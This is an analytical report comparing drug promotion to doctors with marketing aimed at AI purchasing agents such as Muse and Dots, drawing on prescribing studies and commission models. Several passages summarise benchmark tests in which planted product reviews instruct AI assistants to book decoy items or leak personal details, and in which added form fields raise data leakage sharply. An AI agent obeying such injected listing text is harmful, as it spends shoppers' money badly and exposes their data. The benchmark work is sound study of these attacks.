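# Marketing aimed at AI purchasing agents, and what drug promotion to doctors predicts about it

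## How AI agents buy for people, and why doctors are a useful comparison

A purchasing agent is an AI system that compares products and chooses or buys them for a user. The user describes what they want, and the agent searches shops, reads product pages, picks an item and, if the user has connected a means of payment, orders it. Two prominent examples, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, came out in the United States in September 2026.

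When AI agents compare products for shoppers, sellers have reason to try to influence the agents as well as the shoppers. Drug companies have done something similar for decades, aiming a great deal of promotion at doctors because doctors choose the prescription drugs that other people take. Researchers have had a long time to study the effects of that promotion and which rules restrain it. How much of their evidence applies to AI agents depends on how similar the agents are to doctors.

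In this report, the *principal* is the person or organisation for whom someone else chooses, such as a patient or a shopper. The *intermediary*, such as a doctor, a broker or an AI agent, chooses or recommends on the principal's behalf. An AI agent also has an *operator*, the company that runs it, writes its standing instructions and may earn money from sellers. Meta, for example, operates Muse.

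### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a cabin suitcase under $150 that fits a particular airline's size limit. The agent receives this request along with written instructions that apply to every task. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tests such agents in 1,920 booking scenarios. In these scenarios, the standing instructions all come from the user: take the cheapest option that meets the requirements, stay under budget, buy no extras, and ask before sharing certain personal details. An agent on the market also gets instructions from its operator, and users do not ordinarily see those instructions.

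Next the agent searches, either by opening a shop's website as a person would or by calling a tool, a program that returns data such as prices and dimensions. It then reads the listings. Liu's results page shows six options, and in 46% of the test situations the deciding feature appears only on a details page, so an agent that never opens one has to guess. Then the agent chooses a product. Liu fixed the right answer in advance, usually the cheapest option that meets the user's requirement, and placed beside it a decoy that also meets the requirement but costs 10–25% more and has the highest rating.

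Payment is the last step. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The payment network issues a token, a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop handles the real one. These measures protect well against theft and unwanted purchases, but less well against a bad choice among suitcases, because the items, total and card don't show which options the agent passed over. OpenAI expects users to eventually replace item-by-item approval with limits on spending, categories or time periods.

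A seller can enter this path at three points.

A seller's payment to an agent's operator can take effect before any search begins, by changing the agent's standing instructions or the list of shops it searches. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI currently takes no cut of Wallet purchases. A fee on completed sales gives an operator some reason to prefer a purchase to no purchase and, if the fee differs between sellers, to prefer one seller to another, though the operator may not act on it.

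Another is the listing. The seller writes the title, the description and the product feed, which is a file of prices and specifications that software can read. OpenAI's playbook for businesses covers uploading these feeds. The agent also reads reviews, and some of Liu's scenarios include a review with instructions for AI assistants to book the decoy.

The third is placement, where the seller pays the shop, not the operator, for a higher position on the results page. The listing usually carries a "sponsored" label to show that the seller paid. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly 10% of its revenue, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). Agents that skip advertisements leave Amazon with less to sell. Amazon blocked Muse from its store in September 2026, citing its user agreements. People familiar with later talks between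 Amazon and Meta told Herrera that advertising and the handling of search results were two major points of negotiation.

### The doctor, the patient and the sales representative

A patient with high blood pressure sees a doctor, who picks one of several suitable drugs. The patient takes it, and an insurer or a public health service often pays most of the bill. Influencing one doctor is worth far more to a drug company than influencing one patient, because the doctor will face the same decision with hundreds of patients. So the company sends the doctor a sales representative with product information, free samples and perhaps lunch. The trade calls these visits *detailing*.

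Drug representatives influence doctors partly because doctors learn from them. *Pharmaceutical marketing and patient trust* (Makowska, Ozaki and Ozieranski, 2026) cites a study of 107 family doctors in England for whom representatives were the top source of information about prescription drugs. The paper also describes reciprocity, in which a doctor who has accepted a gift feels some obligation to return the favor, and prescribing is the obvious way to do it. Only a minority of doctors accept that any of this affects them, though they more readily believe that it affects their colleagues. The visits also have some benefits for patients, because samples let people try a drug for free and the industry funds training that doctors might otherwise go without.

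Many patients notice drug marketing to doctors. Makowska and colleagues surveyed 1,057 Polish adults in 2023, and 83.4% recalled at least one of six signs of it, such as a company logo in the surgery or a representative in the building. Those who had encountered a representative trusted doctors about a third of a point less on a ten-point scale, while those who had received a free sample trusted them slightly more. The survey cannot establish that marketing caused these differences. A patient who sees a logo on the wall may suspect influence, but cannot tell from it whether the prescription would otherwise have been different.

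### What the two cases share, and where they part

Neither a doctor who prescribes a drug nor an AI agent that buys a suitcase will use the product or bear its cost. If a seller's influence leads them to choose a worse or more expensive product, someone else bears the loss.

The principal also can't easily check the choice made for them. A patient lacks the training. A shopper is better placed, since suitcases are easier to judge than blood-pressure drugs, but a proper check means repeating the search they wanted to hand over. Liu similarly argues that a user who has to confirm every step hasn't delegated anything. Unlike an insured patient, a shopper normally pays the whole price and can see it before approving, so a grossly overpriced choice should stand out more in shopping than in medicine, though a suitcase that costs $20 more than an equally good one probably won't.

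The differences matter more for prediction.

An AI agent gains nothing from lunch, a speaking fee or a trip to a conference, so whatever part of drug promotion works through gratitude or ambition has no direct counterpart in the software. But drug representatives also make arguments, which marketers can give to an agent as text. Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor, says in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) that bots are "typically more consistent and rational than we humans are". Being consistent doesn't make them hard to influence, though. In Liu's tests, attempts to extract a personal detail succeeded 41% of the time with planted reviews and 0.7% of the time without them.

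An agent also runs as many copies. Users can name and personalise their own Muse, and the copies will differ in what they remember and what they have been asked to do. But to the extent that they run on the same model, a sentence in a listing that shifts one copy's choices will tend to shift the others'. Drug companies have to persuade doctors more or less one at a time, and doctors vary, so a tactic that works on a popular agent could be worth far more to a seller than winning over any one doctor. Uniformity also helps in defence, because an operator that finds a weakness can correct it in every copy with one update, which is impossible with doctors.

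Finally, payments to an AI agent's operator work differently from gifts to a doctor. The doctor who accepts a drug company's lunch also writes the prescription. With an AI agent, the operator receives the money but the software makes the choice, and the money can affect that choice only through what the operator builds, such as an instruction, a ranking rule or a list of partner shops. A closer medical parallel might be a hospital that takes money from a drug company and then decides which drugs its doctors may prescribe. An operator could keep its income entirely separate from the agent's choices, whereas a person would find it harder to keep a sense of obligation out of a decision. But an operator could also write a single line of instructions that influences the agent's choices more than a lunch influences a doctor's.

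### Integrity, and a test for its loss

The thing at stake in both cases is the *integrity of delegated choice*: the condition that the intermediary's choice follows the principal's interests and true facts about the products, not payments or empty persuasion. When a seller's payment or persuasion changes what the intermediary chooses, and the principal's interests don't account for the change, that is *steering*. Its size is a difference between two probabilities, with the products and the principal held fixed:

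steering = P(choice with the influence) − P(choice without it)

In the suitcase example, with invented numbers, suitcase A costs $100 and suitcase B costs $120, and they are equally good for this user. A researcher gives an agent the same request 1,000 times with plain listings, and it picks B in 120 runs, or 12%. The researcher then adds the unsupported phrase "travellers' favourite" to B's listing and repeats the 1,000 runs. The agent picks B in 300 of them, or 30%. Steering is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. If every diverted choice would otherwise have gone to A, the phrase costs users an average of 0.18 × $20 = $3.60 per purchase, or $3.6 million over a million such purchases.

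Such shares vary a little by chance between batches of runs. With 1,000 independent runs on each side, the 95% margin of error on the 18-point difference is about 3.5 points either way. With only 50 on each side, it is about 16 points, so the confidence interval would barely exclude zero.

This definition depends on holding the products fixed. If B's seller had cut the price to $90 and the agent had switched to B, that would be ordinary competition, and good for the user. The same would apply if the agent had switched because of a true and relevant fact that the plain listing left out, such as a longer warranty. So the comparison is valid only when the added influence gives the user no new reason to want the product.

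The test measures only the effect of what differs between the two sets of runs, so it misses any influence present in both, such as an operator's instruction to favour partner brands, unless the researcher can remove that influence from one set. A steering of zero also doesn't mean that the agent chose well. An agent that always takes the first item on the page will score zero on the "travellers' favourite" test and still serve its user badly.

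Liu's benchmark has this paired design. Each of its 192 situations runs once as a control and again under nine variants, each changing one thing the agent encounters. Some variants don't concern which product the agent picks, but the effect is still measured as the difference from the control. Across 17 models whose weights anyone can download, adding two "recommended" fields to an order form raised the share of runs in which the agent sent an unneeded personal detail from 2.4% to 58%, a difference of about 56 points. Sponsored labels shifted choices only slightly in this setting.

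Nobody can run the same experiment on doctors, because a doctor can't see the same patient for the first time twice, once after a company lunch and once without it. Researchers have mostly had to compare doctors who took payments with doctors who didn't, or the same doctors before and after. If sales representatives prefer to visit doctors who already like the product, part of the difference between the groups existed before any payment. These comparisons also require records of who received what, and Makowska and colleagues note that European countries lack the government-run databases of payments and prescriptions that large American studies rely on. The evidence on doctors spans a long period and comes from real decisions, but it often leaves causes unclear. Studies of AI agents are recent and mostly use simulated shops, where researchers can isolate a cause.

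### How far delegated buying had come by late 2026

Muse had the clearest early success. Herrera reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by October 2026, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls shopping its top use. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarizing Zuckerberg's remarks to analysts in *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, reports that over a quarter of users were placing orders with Muse and that the average order was more than $200.

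Dots spread more slowly. OpenAI first offered them on a $100-a-month plan, then opened them to subscribers on the $20 plan on December 2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). American subscribers on either plan can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). A Dot can also act without a new request. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal.

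Agents still made only a tiny share of all purchases. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose on Black Friday 2026, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. Zuckerberg counted the share of Muse's own users who order, while Manic counted the share of all orders on one day, so their numbers conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that few customers were buying through outside agents. Jassy and Zuckerberg both have an interest in how large the trend appears, but Manic's figure fits Jassy's description better. *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (Adobe, 2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% over the year before, though this figure measures visits rather than purchases.

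In late 2026, the typical AI intermediary recommended a product and the human clicked "buy". Marketers can still steer purchases through an agent that only recommends, just as drug companies can through a doctor, who prescribes the drug but doesn't buy it.

The large figures for shopping through AI agents are forecasts. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that agents could account for $190 billion to $385 billion of American online spending by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the market. *The next customer brands need to win over isn't human* (Weinbren, 2026) reports that Mastercard expects one person in ten to routinely shop and pay through agents by 2030.

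Sellers were already preparing for these predictions to come true. In March, the British retailer John Lewis announced an investment to get its products onto ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The sportswear chain JD Sports had already arranged for American shoppers to buy through the same three in a single click. At Very Group, an online retailer where AI search brought in less than 2% of traffic, the digital director, Sarah Hanna, told Weinbren that product information needs to be accurate, detailed and structured. Preparing listings for agents in this way is harmless and also helps shoppers. The consultancy EY asked consumer-products executives about the broader ability to influence what AI recommends. Of those executives, 47% thought it would be essential to staying competitive over the next five years, and 20% thought their company could already do it.

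## Gifts and payments to doctors: how much they change prescribing

Between 2014 and 2016, drug and device companies gave American doctors $6.5 billion in promotional payments. Most of the payments were cheap meals. Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, calculate that payments above $1,000 were about 3% of the total number but nearly 80% of the money. These large payments typically go to a small number of specialists for speaking or consulting.

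Since 2013, a federal law has required companies to report each payment they make to doctors. Researchers match these reports to prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance that covers Americans over 65. Doctors who take a company's money clearly prescribe more of its drugs. It is harder to tell how much of the difference the payments cause, because companies may choose to pay doctors who already like the product.

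### Paid doctors compared with unpaid doctors

Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, searched for every study up to September 2020 that had compared payments with prescribing. They found 36 studies, containing 101 analyses. In 89 of the analyses, doctors who took payments prescribed more of the paying company's drug, more brand-name drugs or more expensive drugs. In 30 studies, every analysis showed this positive association, and the other six had a mix of positive and null results.

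The count is lopsided, but 21 of the 36 studies had a serious risk of bias, and studies that find no link are harder to publish. Of the 36 studies, 35 were American, according to JournalFeed, which summarises medical research for clinicians.

Mitchell and colleagues think the association is probably causal because 25 studies found that prescribing rose with the number or size of payments, and nine found that the increase came after the payments. I would give more weight to the timing, since a company may pay the most to doctors who already favour its drug. Prescribing would then rise with payments even if the payments had no effect.

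In Washington DC, prescribers who took gifts from drug companies wrote more expensive prescriptions, but this doesn't show that the gifts were the cause. Wood, Podrasky and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia*, found that the average prescription cost $85 among prescribers who took no gifts in 2013, $114 among those who took less than $500 and $189 among those who took more. But the gift takers also wrote more than twice as many prescriptions each, 892 compared with 389, so companies would have had reason to visit them anyway. The comparison also combines specialties, and in eleven specialty groups gifts had no significant link to cost. Wood and colleagues accept that companies may give more to those who already prescribe expensive drugs, but argue that the gifts would still help to maintain prescribing that benefits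 the industry.

The best-known study of small gifts is more careful. In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) examined 279,669 doctors and four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. The researchers compared doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug with doctors who had received none, and reported the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio of 2 means that one group's odds are twice the other's.

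| Promoted drug | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio, one meal against none | Share this would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The last column estimates how many extra prescriptions each ratio represents by applying it to the drug's average share, which only approximates its share among doctors who had no meal. The largest ratio, for desvenlafaxine, amounts to less than one extra prescription in a hundred.

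DeJong and colleagues adjusted for specialty, region, practice size and many other factors, including how often each doctor prescribed brand-name drugs in general, according to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals*. This doesn't account for doctors who already preferred rosuvastatin in particular. The result is also harder to interpret because the meals took place from August to December 2013 but the prescriptions cover the whole year, so many of them came before the recorded meal. DeJong and colleagues call their finding an association rather than an effect.

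### Following the same doctor over time

A better comparison is between a doctor's prescribing after a payment and the same doctor's prescribing before it. Agha and Zeltzer did this for Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, three blood thinners that were new and expensive when their data began in 2014. Simplified, their model is:

patients on the drug = usual level + specialty's change + group trend + δ × paid quarters so far

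The usual level is specific to each doctor and drug, so a doctor who has always prescribed a lot of Xarelto doesn't distort the result. The specialty's change captures how prescribing of the drug changed that quarter among, for example, all cardiologists. The coefficient δ is then the number of extra patients per quarter associated with each additional quarter in which the doctor received a payment.

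Agha and Zeltzer included the group trend because doctors who went on to receive payments were already increasing their use of the drug faster than other doctors. They estimated this earlier trend as a straight line, subtracted it, and found that prescribing still accelerated after the first payment. The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether a straight line is a good estimate of what these doctors would have prescribed without the money. Doctors often take up a new drug slowly at first and then faster. If these doctors did so, some of the acceleration would have happened without the payments.

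With the trend removed, receiving a food payment (median $13) in a given quarter raised a doctor's prescribing of the drug by about 5%. Receiving a speaking or consulting payment, which averaged over $2,200 per transaction, raised it by about 6%. But the specialists who got these larger fees already prescribed far more, so their 6% increase meant about six times as many extra patients as the 5% increase from food payments.

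The fees also affected doctors who weren't paid. When one doctor took a speaking or consulting payment, each colleague who shared patients with that doctor prescribed about 1.8% more. This is useful evidence because the company hadn't selected the colleagues for payment, although it did tend to select well-connected doctors. Some of the increase is probably routine renewal, such as a family doctor continuing a drug that a paid cardiologist started. Only 8–10% of the extra prescribing went to patients who had taken no blood thinner in the previous year.

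Agha and Zeltzer roughly estimate that a $30 food payment brings in about $260 of extra revenue per quarter. Paying a doctor $3,000 in fees over a quarter brings in about $1,600 from that doctor, which is less than the fees, but another $5,300 from an average of 62 colleagues. They estimate that all the payments together raised sales of these drugs over three years from $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion, an increase of 23%.

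Other studies that follow doctors over time find similar effects from a single payment. Agha and Zeltzer report that Carey, Lieber and Miller, using a comparable design, found a 4% increase. Carey, Daly and Li (2025), in *Nothing for Something*, also found a 4% increase, this time for cancer drugs over the twelve months after a payment. The increase began sharply in the month of the payment and faded within a year. Selection could explain this only if companies repeatedly paid doctors in the month those doctors were about to prescribe more anyway. That could happen sometimes, since a doctor who is becoming interested in a drug may be more willing to have lunch with its representative, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

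*The cost of influence* (Newham and Valente, 2024) estimates that each dollar a doctor receives adds $23 to diabetes drug costs, because the doctor prescribes more brand-name drugs. An earlier draft put the figure at $30, so the exact number depends on modelling choices. The draft also found that doctors' responses varied widely, mainly because of differences in how much their patients had to pay out of pocket, and doctors seemed easier to influence when patients paid less.

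Some other estimates are much larger. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) pooled six studies, most of which compared paid with unpaid doctors, and found an odds ratio of 2.52. An early version of a statin study, discussed below as the main defence of payments, put the increase at 73%. Selection may inflate the pooled figure, but the studies also measure different things. The 4–6% estimates measure the effect of one more payment, often within a years-long relationship, whereas the statin study tried to measure the effect of the whole relationship. The cumulative effect is probably well above 6%, though nobody has measured it precisely.

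### When the promoted drug is a poor choice

A payment that moves a doctor between two equally good drugs costs money but doesn't hurt the patient's health. Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, looked for cases where the patient had more to lose. They chose four:

- denosumab, a bone drug, for men whose prostate cancer still responds to hormone treatment, where guidelines advise against it
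- drugs that boost white blood cells (G-CSF), for patients whose chemotherapy carries little risk of the fever they prevent
- nab-paclitaxel, which costs much more than ordinary paclitaxel and works no better in breast or lung cancer
- brand-name cancer drugs with a cheaper equivalent.

For each patient, the researchers checked whether the cancer doctor had received any payment connected with the drug in the previous year. The median total was between $60 and $156.

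| Drug | Patients given it, doctor unpaid | Patients given it, doctor paid | Difference within the same doctor, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab | 31.4% | 49.5% | +7.4 (2.5 to 12.2) |
| G-CSF | 26.6% | 32.1% | +0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) |
| Nab-paclitaxel | 7.3% | 15.1% | +1.7 (0.9 to 2.5) |
| Brand-name drug | 88.3% | 83.5% | +1.2 (−6.0 to 8.5) |

The last column compares patients a doctor treated soon after receiving a payment with the same doctor's other patients. More than half of the denosumab gap disappears, along with most of the nab-paclitaxel gap and nearly all of the G-CSF gap. So much of the raw difference reflects which doctors get paid. Paid doctors had also, oddly, appeared to prescribe fewer brand-name drugs, and that difference disappears too. Mitchell and colleagues suspect it arose because doctors at large academic hospitals receive more payments, but the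 hospitals' purchasing rules favour cheaper versions.

The within-doctor figures can also be too low. If years of lunches had already led a doctor to prescribe nab-paclitaxel habitually, and one more lunch changed nothing, this method would show no effect. The denosumab estimate is imprecise because the typical doctor in that group had only one patient, and doctors with one patient provide no data on change over time.

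Even so, 7.4 points is a large difference for a drug that these patients shouldn't ordinarily get and that can cause dangerously low calcium and bone death in the jaw. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that denosumab stands out because the advice against it was more nuanced and perhaps less well known than the advice against G-CSF for low-risk patients, which is on a prominent list of treatments to avoid. This is a guess based on only four drugs, but clear independent advice may reduce a seller's influence.

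### Why a $13 lunch might work

Few doctors would knowingly prescribe a drug in return for lunch, so the conversation may matter more than the food. The lunch gets a sales representative twenty minutes with a busy doctor, who hears a favourable account of the drug and remembers its name. Agha and Zeltzer think information or persuasion more likely explains the effect of small payments, though they don't rule out a sense of obligation. Brax and colleagues pooled six studies and found no difference between gifts, sales visits and company-funded courses, which fits this view, but six studies are too few to show much.

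Reciprocity, the feeling of owing something in return for a gift, is the main alternative explanation. In practice, a gift nearly always comes with a sales pitch, so their effects are hard to separate. Malmendier and Schmidt separated them in a laboratory experiment, *You Owe Me* (2017). A participant chose between two producers' products on behalf of a client, and one of the producers could first give the participant a small gift. The gift carried no information about the product and no promise of further reward. Participants still favoured the giver at the client's expense, even though they understood what the gift was for. This shows that obligation alone can bias a choice, but not how much of the effect of a drug company's lunch on prescribing comes from obligation.

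Doctors' motives seem to matter. Huang, Li and Basu, in *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, used an experiment in which 267 American doctors each divided real money between themselves and an anonymous stranger 25 times, at varying rates of exchange. The researchers classed 18% of the doctors as altruistic, meaning that these doctors clearly gave the stranger's payoff more weight than their own. They then looked up all the doctors' industry payments and prescriptions. The other doctors received $1,775 a year more than the altruistic ones, about twice as much, and only they prescribed more of a drug after a payment for it.

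The contrast was clearest for diabetes drugs and blood thinners, which have close substitutes. For heart drugs with few substitutes, both groups prescribed more after a payment, as one might expect if the representative had told them something useful. The altruistic group has only about 48 doctors, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is, the sales pitch alone can't explain the effect of payments, because both groups presumably heard similar pitches.

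Payments may also bias a doctor who is reasoning honestly and not trying to repay anyone. Dana and Loewenstein (2003), in *A Social Science Perspective on Gifts to Physicians From Industry*, call this self-serving bias. They draw on psychological experiments in which people with a stake in a question failed to judge it objectively even when they had reason to be impartial. On this account, a doctor who enjoys speaking fees and wants them to continue finds the case for the company's drug slightly more convincing than it is.

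Free samples can change prescribing even if the doctor feels no gratitude for them. A doctor who has samples of a brand can start a patient on it immediately at no charge, and once the patient is doing well, there is little reason to switch when the samples run out. There is less evidence for the effect of samples than for that of meals. Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach (2017), in *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, cite a study of American dermatologists in which the use of samples and the prescribing of the sampled brands rose together over the years, with a correlation of 0.92. However, two things that both rise over time will often correlate that strongly by coincidence. The federal payment reports leave out samples for patients, so if representatives bring samples along with lunch, some of the apparent effect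 of the lunch may come from the samples.

### Why doctors think it happens to someone else

Doctors tend to think that drug promotion influences their colleagues more than themselves. In a survey by Steinman and colleagues, which Fickweiler and colleagues summarise, 61% of 105 trainee doctors at an American hospital believed that gifts and contact with representatives didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other doctors were similarly unaffected. These beliefs are hard to reconcile because they concern the same group of people. In a survey of 1,038 German medical students, 24.6% thought that gifts would influence their own future prescribing, and 45.1% thought that gifts would influence their classmates'.

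In a Canadian survey of 105 trainee psychiatrists, those who had received more money and promotional items were more likely to believe that talking to representatives didn't affect them. Accepting gifts may lead people to justify them, or people who feel immune may accept more gifts.

Not all doctors deny being influenced. In an Indian hospital, 61.7% of doctors thought that representatives affected their prescribing, as did nearly half of the doctors in an Ethiopian survey. None of these surveys measured whether the doctors who denied being influenced were wrong, but they do show that a doctor's sincere denial is poor evidence that there was no influence.

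### The case for payments

More prescribing is harmful only if patients were already getting enough of the drug. This point is central to the analysis of a class of heart drugs in *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2025).

One study separates the effect of payments from companies' choice of whom to pay by using the rules that some academic hospitals impose on contact with drug companies. These rules also affect how much companies pay doctors outside the hospitals, so two similar doctors may receive different amounts for reasons largely unrelated to their own preferences. The method assumes that the rules affect outside doctors' prescribing only through payments. That assumption might fail if prescribing habits at a strict hospital also spread to nearby doctors. The study finds that payments increase prescribing and that companies target the doctors who respond most.

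*No Free Lunch?* also considers how much prescribing would be best. A company with few competitors charges far more than its drug costs to make, and the high price discourages some worthwhile prescriptions. Payments to doctors increase prescribing, which in this study brings it closer to the optimal level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug costs $5 to make, sells for $105, and gives one patient a benefit worth $60. A cost-conscious doctor won't prescribe it, so society loses a $60 benefit that would have cost only $5 to provide. If a lunch persuades the doctor to prescribe it, society gains $55, less the cost of the lunch, but the patient and insurer lose $45 while the company gains $100. For a second patient the benefit is worth $200, and the doctor hasn't prescribed the drug only out of habit, so everyone gains if the lunch changes the doctor's mind. For a third patient the drug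 does nothing, so a prescription gains the company $100 and loses the patient and insurer $105.

Which of these patients is typical will vary from drug to drug. For blood thinners, Agha and Zeltzer found no sign that food payments helped doctors choose better which patients to treat. They cite research showing that only about half of the patients who meet the guidelines for one common heart-rhythm disorder receive these drugs. If lunches helped doctors find the other half, prescribing should have grown mostly among patients with more to gain and less risk of harm. But food payments raised prescribing by the same 1.7% among patients at high and low risk of bleeding, the main danger of these drugs. A patient at high risk of bleeding may still be better off with treatment if the risk of a stroke is high too, but a separate test using a stroke-risk score found no improvement either.

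The results for cancer are even less favourable. Mitchell and colleagues studied groups in which denosumab and nab-paclitaxel were not under-used. Carey, Daly and Li found higher spending on cancer drugs but no improvement in patients' survival.

The defence gives a good reason not to assume that every extra prescription is a bad one, but it doesn't show that payments are a good way to correct under-use. Companies pay to promote the drugs that earn them money, which are only sometimes the drugs that patients are missing. When they are, the patient benefits from a choice that the payment influenced, but would have fared worse if a different company had paid for the doctor's lunch.

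### What this predicts for other intermediaries

If other intermediaries resemble doctors, small payments should shift their choices, at least between close substitutes. When the intermediary is software, the sales pitch should still have an effect, but a sense of obligation should not. The pitch is also cheaper to deliver, because a drug company buys lunch to get a doctor's attention, while a purchasing agent reads the seller's listing for free.

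Effects should also grow with the amount of promotion. For doctors, promotion builds up through repeated contact and its effect may wear off within a year, so companies keep coming back. An intermediary that remembers nothing between tasks can't develop a sense of debt or a habit, so the seller would be limited to whatever promotion it can fit into a single decision. Fees can work without gratitude, because anyone who receives one and wants it to continue has a reason to favour the payer, and a larger fee gives them a stronger reason.

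The intermediary probably won't notice, or won't admit, that anything has changed. Self-serving bias requires an interest of one's own, but an intermediary can be wrong about the causes of its choices in other ways, so this prediction doesn't depend on it feeling obliged to the seller. Asking an intermediary whether a seller influenced it is therefore no substitute for comparing its choices with and without the influence. Noticing the influence may not help much either, since Malmendier and Schmidt's participants knew what the gift was for and favoured the giver anyway.

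Newham and Valente's work also suggests a more hopeful prediction for shoppers. If doctors hold back when their patients have to pay, an AI agent that gives real weight to the shopper's costs should be harder to steer towards an expensive product. It would still be easy to steer between two products at the same price.

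## Payments to the companies that run AI agents

Sellers can't give the model inside a purchasing agent anything comparable to the lunches drug companies buy for doctors. A seller could promise in a listing to reward any agent that picks its suitcase, but the agent would receive only the text of that promise, which is persuasion rather than payment.

The operator can receive money, though, and sellers can pay it in several ways. They can buy advertisements beside or inside the agent's answers, or pay an affiliate commission, which is a share of each sale that began with the operator's recommendation. They can also pay a transaction fee for using the operator's checkout, or pay for placement, meaning a better position among the options the agent considers. Sellers can also compensate the operator without paying it cash, for example by charging it less. *Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini,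 2025) analyses Spotify's Discovery Mode, in which music providers accept lower royalties and Spotify recommends their songs more.

An operator that earns money each time a user sees an advertisement gains from longer conversations, and one that earns a percentage of each sale gains from more expensive purchases.

### What operators say about the money

When OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on completed purchases and that the fee would not influence product results. It also said that when several merchants sell the same product, ChatGPT considers whether each one offers the checkout, along with price, quality and availability. So a merchant could gain a better position by offering the checkout, even though OpenAI was not selling positions. In January 2026, OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT and promised to label them,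 keep them separate from answers and not let them influence the answers. As of late 2026, OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases.

Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024. Advertisers paid for the questions to appear, but Perplexity said its own technology would still generate the answers. Google began testing labelled advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search, in 2025. Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps complete a sale.

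Amazon has the most complicated interests of the five, because it runs a shop, sells advertising in that shop and operates an assistant, Rufus, that advises the shop's customers. An essay in ProMarket points out that shoppers used to get reviews, endorsements and rankings from separate sources and could decide how much to trust each. An assistant like Rufus combines them into one answer.

Operators mostly promise that sellers can't pay directly to change the agent's answers. They promise less about which shops the agent can search, which features count in the ranking and which questions the agent asks the user. An operator can keep its promise about answers and still let money influence any of these.

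### How a small commission changes a choice

Economists have a simple way to describe an adviser who cares about the customer but also earns commissions. Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani analysed such advisers in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012). In a stripped-down version, the intermediary recommends the product with the highest score:

score = weight × buyer's net benefit + commission

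The buyer's net benefit is what the product is worth to the buyer minus its price. The weight is how many dollars of income the intermediary would give up to make the buyer one dollar better off.

The two suitcases from earlier are equally good but cost $100 and $120. Suppose that either is worth $150 to the user, that the operator's weight is 0.25, and that only B's seller pays a commission, of 5%.

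| | Suitcase A | Suitcase B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's net benefit | $50 | $30 |
| Benefit × 0.25 | $12.50 | $7.50 |
| Commission | $0 | $6.00 |
| Score | $12.50 | $13.50 |

A scores $5 higher than B without the commission, but B scores $1 higher with it. The user then loses $20 so that the operator can earn $6. In general, commissions change the choice when the difference between them is larger than the weight times the difference in benefit to the buyer.

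If the suitcases cost the same, any commission would decide between them. This matches the prediction, drawn from drug promotion to doctors, that small payments matter most between close substitutes. If both sellers paid 5%, the operator would earn $5 on A and $6 on B, and that $1 difference would change the choice only if the weight were below 0.05. Equal commission rates therefore distort choices much less than a commission that only one seller pays, though they still slightly favour the more expensive product.

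### Reputation and competition

An operator can have a high weight for purely selfish reasons. Suppose it earns $40 a year from each user, and a user who discovers a bad recommendation leaves. The $6 commission is worth taking only if the chance of losing the $40 is below 15%. The chance is probably well below that for a $20 difference between two similar suitcases.

Users may prefer answers that contain unlabelled advertising. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no advertisements, with labelled ones or with unlabelled ones woven into its answers. Participants found the answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than those without advertisements, but called the advertising manipulative once the researchers revealed it. Hidden advertising can therefore damage an operator's reputation, but only after someone discovers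 it.

Competition could help if users moved to operators with better recommendations. In an experiment by Schleef (2026), people made better choices with an algorithm that served only their interests than with a biased one. The amount they would pay for the better algorithm varied widely but was positive on average, which suggests that some operators could sustain a business by selling unbiased advice. However, the participants knew they were choosing between two algorithms, while a shopper comparing Muse with a Dot has no description of what each one favours.

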